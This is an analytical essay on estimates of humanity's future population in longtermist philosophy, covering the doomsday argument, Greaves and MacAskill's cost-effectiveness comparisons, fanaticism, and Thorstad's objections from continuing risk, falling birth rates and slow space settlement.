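The physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument challenges all of these numbers without using any astronomy. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If 10^14 people will ever live, we are among the first 0.1 per cent or so, and if 10^30 will, we are far earlier still. The argument treats such an early position as evidence that the future is small. If you regard yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, you have only a 10 per cent chance of being in the first tenth, so you should be 90 per cent confident that the total will stay below about 1.2 trillion. The smallest total in the table is eight times that.

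Newberry replies that philosophers dispute the reasoning. Some accept the *self-indication assumption*, that you are more likely to exist if more people do. A future with a thousand times as many people makes your early birth rank a thousand times less likely, but it also makes your being born a thousand times more likely, so the two effects cancel. One problem with the assumption is that it favours any theory on which the universe contains more observers, so someone who accepts it could become nearly certain of such a theory without any astronomical evidence.

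He also points out, following Ord, that the doomsday argument predicts an infinite expected number of people if time is unlimited. Under the argument, the chance that the total exceeds *k* times the number born so far is 1/*k*, and a distribution of that shape has no finite average. This is true but does little to help his case, because his own table caps the total at 10^54. Each tenfold increase in the cap adds only about 270 billion expected lives, and only 43 such increases separate the 117 billion people born so far from 10^54, so the expected number is about 10^13.

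Newberry's remaining reply is that birth rank sets only a starting point, which other evidence can override. This answers someone who starts with birth rank and knows nothing else. It is less effective against Carter's version, which starts with the probabilities supported by the other evidence and divides each by the corresponding total number of births. Suppose the evidence leaves a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out after 200 billion births and a 90 per cent chance that it does so after 10^30. After the adjustment, the expected total is about two trillion. The large estimates therefore depend on rejecting the random draw or accepting self-indication. Many philosophers do one or the other, but they disagree about which.

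### The largest scenario decides

A month after Newberry's report, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used his figures in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) to argue for *strong longtermism*, the view that what people do now matters mainly because of how it affects the far future. The paper reprints six of his estimates, including the mistaken 10^36 for the Milky Way, and leaves out the reachable universe. It later became a chapter of the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). In another chapter, *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) cite a later manuscript of the paper for a range of 10^18 to 10^45 people and advise readers to be very cautious about such numbers.

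Greaves and MacAskill note that when scenarios differ by many orders of magnitude, the largest one with any probability tends to determine the average. A 0.01 per cent chance of 10^36 biological lives in the Milky Way adds 10^32 to the expected number, and it hardly matters how the other 99.99 per cent is divided among smaller futures. Even a 50 per cent chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number.

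The expected number therefore depends heavily on which futures someone includes. With the Milky Way's corrected total, the same 0.01 per cent chance contributes 10^37 lives. Including digital persons throughout the reachable universe at the same odds raises the expected number to 10^50. Grilo shows the effect with a smoother distribution that gives equal probability to every order of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^54. Half the probability lies below about 10^38 or 10^39, but the average is 1.4 × 10^52.

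Grilo also questions the next step, multiplying this average by a reduction in extinction risk. Preventing extinction this decade makes worlds with almost no future less likely, but it need not make vast futures proportionally more likely, because humanity might die out a little later in most of the saved worlds. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that averting a death usually adds a good deal to life expectancy, unless it postpones the death by only moments. His reply seems right as a default. Someone who thinks the saved worlds would have unusually short futures needs to give a reason, such as humanity being in a long period of danger.

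### Lives saved per $100

Greaves and MacAskill use smaller numbers in their calculations than the table's large totals. They think any reasonable expected number is at least 10^24. A 0.1 per cent chance of the Solar System estimate is enough to reach that figure, so the Milky Way error doesn't affect it. For sceptics they add a low estimate of 10^18 and a "restricted" estimate of 10^14, the latter for a future with no space settlement and no digital persons. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reaches 10^14 differently, from a 0.1 per cent chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for a billion years.

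Greaves and MacAskill compare insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000, with several ways of reducing risk. Their best-documented example is the Spaceguard Survey, NASA's search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, which cost $71 million by 2012. They assume that an impact by an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that a warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth. On those assumptions, the survey lowered the risk of extinction by 5 × 10^-16 for every $100.

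| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The survey therefore saved a life for 20 cents on the low estimate and $2,000 on the restricted one, but that money is already spent. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost over $3 million per life on the restricted estimate, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that bednets are better at that price. Bednets also narrowly beat pandemic preparation. Only spending on AI still favours the far future by a wide margin, and that result depends on two guesses: that the chance of catastrophe this century is 0.1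 per cent, and that $1 billion of spending would avert 1 per cent of it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for work of this kind. Their case therefore depends on their most speculative assumptions about spending when it uses the restricted, Earth-bound estimate, which assumes the least about the future.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that the survey was a good longtermist investment, and puts its cost at about $7 per life even if the future holds only 10^13 lives. His inputs actually give roughly $42,000 per life. He assumes that asteroids over a kilometre wide strike once in 6,000 centuries, and that a strike has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but the $7 figure leaves out the strike rate. With that rate included, $70 million saves about 1,700 expected lives, at ten times the cost of saving a life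 with bednets. On his assumptions too, the future must hold more than 10^13 lives for the survey to save lives more cheaply than bednets.

### Fanaticism

Many people who accept expected values in ordinary decisions are reluctant to rely on them when a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is involved. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but almost certainly saves nobody. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it always prefers such gambles once the possible benefit is large enough, however small the chance. With totals like 10^54 lives at stake, a fanatical theory could favor an extremely small chance of securing them over any present need. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most likely ways their argument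 could fail.

Part of their answer is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. They cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a certain good outcome and changes it in steps. Each step lowers the chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value and makes the prize vastly better. Each step looks like an improvement, yet after about 2,750 of them the chance is one in a trillion. Someone who rejects the final gamble must either deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, or refuse at some step to accept a 1 per cent loss of probability, however good the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call such refusal timid and show that it leads to extreme caution elsewhere, which is a serious objection to it. The argument shows that every option conflicts with something people find obvious, but not that fanaticism is true, and Thorstad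 cites several philosophers who would still give small chances less than their full weight.

Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the chances in their argument are so small. Nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bike ride, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. They guess that spending $1 billion on AI safety would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is ten times higher. They admit that this reply is weaker for individuals, since a $10,000 donation would have only a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing one.

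Asteroid detection does worse, even when a whole society undertakes it. On their figures, the entire Spaceguard Survey reduced the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3 billion, and finding the remaining large asteroids would reduce it by 1 in 300 billion. Both reductions are far smaller than the helmet's one in a million, although asteroid detection is the example with the best evidence. The example that does meet that threshold relies on a guess.

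The comparison with helmets also covers only the chance of averting a catastrophe. A cyclist knows roughly what a life is worth, but the value of preventing extinction also depends on how large the future turns out to be, which is uncertain. If an estimate of 10^24 expected lives rests on a 0.1 per cent chance of settling the Solar System, the chance that $1 billion both averts an AI catastrophe and secures that future is about 1 in 100 million. A rule that ignores chances below one in a million would forbid the spending if applied to this combined chance, but allow it if applied to each chance separately.

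## Objections from continuing risk and falling birth rates, 2023 to 2026

The benefit of work to prevent extinction is the increase in humanity's chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the number of lives expected if it survives. An increase of one in a million adds 10^10 expected lives if survival would lead to 10^16 lives, but only 5,000 if it would lead to 5 × 10^9.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that Bostrom and his successors greatly overestimate the expected number of lives. He thinks they neglect the dangers of later centuries and assume that people will fill whatever room they have. The journal *Ethics* accepted the paper, and replies continued into late 2025.

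### Ten million dangerous centuries

Bostrom's smallest total, 10^16 lives, requires humanity to last ten million centuries. His example of cutting cumulative risk by 10^-8 therefore makes sense only if humanity has at least a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long after the cut. If the *period risk*, the chance of catastrophe within one century, is always *r*, the chance of lasting that long is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000, which is at least 10^-8 only if *r* is no higher than 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Ord's estimate for the present century is one in six, about 90,000 times higher.

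Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's seemingly tiny cut in risk is actually enormous, and that most of it depends on people we can't control. If one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, 100,000 later generations must run no risk at all to bring the average risk per generation back to one in a million.

Ord replied in a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the action Bostrom describes doesn't have to create this safety itself. The action makes later generations likelier to exist, and they need only have some chance of achieving the safety. He also pointed out that the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so risks this low do occur in nature.

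Ord is right that Bostrom made no error, but Ord's reply shows how much depends on the chance of later safety. If that chance is one in a million, which Ord offers as a sufficient minimum, this century's risk must fall by one percentage point to add 10^-8 to the chance of lasting a billion years. If the chance of later safety is one in a hundred, a fall of 0.0001 percentage points is enough.

### Expected lives under constant risk

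Thorstad also recalculates the totals themselves. If *c* people live in each century and the risk stays at *r*, the expected number of future lives is

*c* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = *c*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent, humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of lives.

| Future | Lives with no risk | *r* = 20% | *r* = 1% | *r* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth for a billion years, 10^9 people | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
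| Earth for a million years, 10^10 people | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

With the risk included, Bostrom's billion-year estimate gives fewer lives than Newberry's million-year estimate, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive into the extra time and Bostrom assumed a smaller population. As Thorstad acknowledges, the last two rows are still far too high, because they assume the full population from the start. Settling the galaxy would take hundreds of centuries even at the speed of light, and at a 20 per cent risk per century the chance of surviving 500 centuries is about 10^-48.

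In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad calculates what an action is worth under the same assumptions. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives the century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, counting this one. The *r* cancels, so the action is worth *f* × *c* lives, and even abolishing the century's risk is worth only one century of human life. Halving a risk of 20 per cent does no more good than halving a risk of 2 per cent. People who want others to take extinction seriously often stress how high the risk is, but this doesn't strengthen their case if the risk stays high. Ord had made much the same point in *The Precipice*.

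If centuries become more valuable over time, reducing risk is worth more, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If a century's value rises with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century, compared with about 50,000 times for cutting a 0.2 per cent risk by a tenth.

Even one century of human life includes a great many people. Ord says that high continuing risk reduces the benefit from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'". If Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety is right, and we assume ten billion people per century and a constant 20 per cent risk, spending $1 billion on it would save an expected 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, half the cost of saving a life with bednets.

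Thorstad's own example makes preventing catastrophes look less cost-effective than Greaves and MacAskill's does. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes could save a year of life for as little as 13 cents. With a constant 20 per cent risk from all sources, and a benefit confined to this century, Thorstad's best figure is $250, compared with his benchmark of $100 for global health work. The two examples differ because Greaves and MacAskill assume that each dollar reduces risk by about twelve times as much. Under constant high risk, the comparison with bednets depends on the cost of reducing risk and hardly at all on the size of the distant future.

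### Whether the danger will pass

Someone who is unsure whether risk will stay constant, as the constant-risk formula assumes, should average over several possible futures. A 1 per cent credence in humanity lasting the full billion years adds 10^14 expected lives, 25,000 times the 4 × 10^9 in the table. Joe Benton and Dan Keys both made similar arguments in comments on Eevee and Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). They preferred a model with a dangerous period now and a much safer one afterwards if humanity survives.

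Thorstad accepts that this "time of perils" could restore the large numbers. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20 per cent during the dangerous period and lower afterwards. The results, in multiples of the present century's value, are these:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
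| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Even a temporary period of danger has to be short. If it lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety, no matter how much people reduce the risk in the first century.

Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that many countries already contain a twentieth of the world's people, so a world government would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as they do. That is a real gain, but far smaller than the fall in risk the argument needs.

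Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose. Under some conditions, this spending drives the risk of extinction towards zero. But consumption causes the danger in his model, whereas the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. His result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, and Thorstad doubts that countries will when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and later generations.

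Space settlement would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 per century, so removing them would barely change his estimate of one in six for all risks combined. Thorstad doubts that colonies within the Solar System would be safe from an engineered disease or a hostile AI that had already overcome everyone on Earth. The distances between stars might give better protection, but only after many millennia. Rendall (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that settlement could lower the risk enough.

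These are good reasons to doubt that risk will fall permanently, but the argument requires such a fall to be extremely unlikely. For a safe billion years to contribute less than 4 × 10^9 expected lives, its probability must be below about one in 2.5 million, and nothing Thorstad says about wisdom, growth or space supports a probability that low. He also leaves aside one of the possibilities his critics rely on most, which is that advanced AI ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. He thinks this possibility raises too many questions for one paper.

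In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) assigns a 10 per cent chance to near-zero risk being achievable and a 10 per cent chance to humanity surviving long enough to reach it. These two estimates divide the value of preventing extinction by a hundred, which is a small reduction when the totals are as large as 10^52. The blogger also claims that the expected number of lives is infinite, because there is some chance that people will find a way to create infinitely many. A commenter, Arepo, replied that the same chance exists whatever one does. Every option would then have infinite expected value, and the calculation could no longer rank them.

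Thorstad replied to Benton and Keys that attaching a probability to a hopeful scenario isn't a reason to believe in it. He thinks someone still has to explain why risk would fall while technology, which he takes to be its source, keeps advancing. That is fair, but a probability of one in 2.5 million needs an explanation too. Ord suggests that critics would do better to accept the averages and question whether people should act on averages that come mostly from unlikely, very long futures. Another commenter on the 2025 reply noted that donors who thought they were protecting a future that was likely to be large would learn that they were betting on some technology or institution that nearly eliminates risk, and that many might not want to make that bet.

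### Fewer births

Thorstad's remaining objection is that carrying capacity measures how many people a place could support, not how many will be born there. Thorstad thinks the objection keeps most of its force even if the danger soon passes.

His evidence comes from Geruso and Spears (2023), two economists at the University of Texas. In *With a Whimper*, they follow the United Nations' central projection to 2100, then assume every country converges on 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. Under that assumption, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, about a quarter of the number born so far. They chose 1.66 as an illustration and say it isn't a prediction.

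The total is small for the same reason as under constant risk. Replacing a generation takes about 2.05 births per woman, so at 1.66 each generation is about a fifth smaller than the one before. All the generations together then add up to roughly five times the first, and about four billion people are born per generation today. Changing the fertility rate affects the total less than one might expect. At 1.0, South Korea's rate in their table, about 20 billion births remain, and at 1.8 about 35 billion. Annual births, now over 130 million, fall below 10 million in 2270 at the lower rate and in 2660 at the higher.

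Geruso and Spears found 27 countries with reliable records where women's average number of children over a lifetime had fallen below 1.9, and in none of them has it since risen above 2. They also cite a forecast that gives a 90 per cent chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300. *The Depopulation Bomb* (Ip, 2025) reports that the United Nations put global fertility at 2.25 in 2024, the lowest on record. Two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below 2.

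The usual reply is that groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually make up most of the population. Geruso and Spears answer that fertility is falling in these groups too, and that many children raised in them leave. They cite an estimate that differences between groups raise fertility by only about 4 per cent in populations averaging fewer than three children, and a simulation in which a very fertile minority took around seven centuries to greatly affect the world's population. Their answer is strong for the year 2300 but weak for the next billion years, because seven centuries is a tiny part of that time.

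Thorstad is sceptical that better technology would raise birth rates by making children easier to have, because washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours arrived while birth rates were falling. Geruso and Spears say artificial wombs and robot nannies might work someday, but doubt that anyone should count on them within 300 years, especially if there are fewer and fewer scientists to invent them.

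Digital persons are a bigger problem for the objection from falling birth rates. Thorstad leaves them out of his calculation and grants that digital populations designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available capacity than humans would. Birth rates are therefore weak evidence about totals such as 10^52 and 10^58, which consist almost entirely of digital persons.

Even for humans, the figure of 30 billion holds only if fertility stays low until nobody is left. Geruso and Spears call it "silly" to follow the projection that far. They want to show that within a few centuries there might be too few people to sustain a complex economy or survive a disaster. In the 2025 version of their chapter (in the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues), they leave open whether the population would stabilise at a few hundred million. If it stayed at 200 million on Earth for a billion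 years, there would be 2 × 10^15 lives, a fifth of Bostrom's smallest total.

Their book *After the Spike* (2025) argues to a wider audience that the world should worry about having too few people, according to Oppenheimer's *Making the Case for People* (2025). Nater's *Population collapse?* (2025), published by the campaign group Population Connection, rejects their claim that a smaller population would bring no relief. That dispute is about quality of life and has little bearing on how many people could live.

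### Disasters with no recovery

Low birth rates also affect Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. He assumed that the survivors would rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested this assumption against standard economic models of population and found that it often fails. Their revised chapter appeared in the Oxford volume in 2025.

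For each disaster, Alexandrie and Eden divide the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. Extinction has a ratio of 1 because both shares are 100%. They assume that governments already divide spending among dangers so that another dollar spent on any of them would do the same good for people now alive. Someone who also cares about future people should then work on the danger with the highest ratio. Extinction comes first only if every other disaster has a ratio below 1, which they stress requires the population to recover at least partly.

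If a nuclear war destroyed half the world's people and half its factories, houses and machines, each survivor would have as much capital to work with as before. Wages would stay the same, so people would have no economic reason to want larger families. The population would permanently remain half what it would have been without the war, and the ratio would be 1. By the same reasoning, Parfit's smaller war could destroy 99 per cent of future lives as well as present ones.

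The three models give different results for a disaster that kills people but leaves capital intact. If social norms set family size, the ratio is again 1. If natural resources limit the population, each survivor has more resources, and the population recovers. In the third model, scarce labour raises wages, which makes time spent on children more expensive. Population losses can then grow, and the ratio peaks at about 2.4 for a disaster that kills 35 per cent of people. Alexandrie and Eden treat this peak only as proof that some disasters could have a ratio above 1.

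To show that the argument applies to things money can buy, they combine bednets with $40,000 of new capital for each person saved, enough to keep wages unchanged. The total cost is $45,000 per life saved. If the future holds 10^24 lives, they calculate that $100 would add nearly 3 × 10^11 more, though they warn readers not to take this literally. That is about a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic preparation.

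The warning is justified because the calculation takes its total from one theory of population and its multiplier from another. The total of 10^24 is based on a small chance that people fill the Solar System to capacity, with energy limiting their number. Populations recover in that model, so one extra ancestor in the 2020s would add nobody. Alexandrie and Eden reply that even if resources set the limit, saving lives isn't the only way to enlarge the future, since permanently adding resources would enlarge it too.

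Programmes also cannot target disasters of exactly one size. Vaccines and disease monitoring reduce the risk of mild epidemics, catastrophic ones and extinction all at once, so the ratio for any real programme is an average across many sizes of disaster. This makes it harder to show either that something beats preventing extinction or that nothing does.

### The pace of space settlement

Tarsney's 2023 model is much more optimistic about population. As Thorstad describes it, $1 million can either buy 10,000 years of healthy life now or slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. After that, people spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they settle yields 5 per cent as much value as the Earth. They continue until extinction, which has the same probability every year. Improving the odds of survival is the better option if that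 annual probability is below 0.000135, or about 1.3 per cent per century.

Thorstad changes only the speed of settlement in Tarsney's model. He supposes that a colony needs a thousand years to become crowded enough for people to leave, and that the next star is five light-years away. Settlement then advances at 0.5 per cent of light speed, and the long-term option is better only if the annual risk is below 0.0000145, or about 0.145 per cent per century. If the annual risk equals Tarsney's original threshold, Thorstad says, the near-term option would be 500 times better, although his inputs imply nearly 5,000 times.

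The number of settled stars grows with the cube of both speed and time, so the expected value of settlement is roughly proportional to the cube of the speed divided by the fourth power of the annual risk. Settling twenty times more slowly therefore lowers Thorstad's risk threshold by a factor of only about nine. The fourth power also makes the result very sensitive to uncertainty about the risk. If the risk is a tenth of that threshold, settlement is worth about 10,000 times as much as at the threshold, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a risk that low would be enough for the long-term option to break even.
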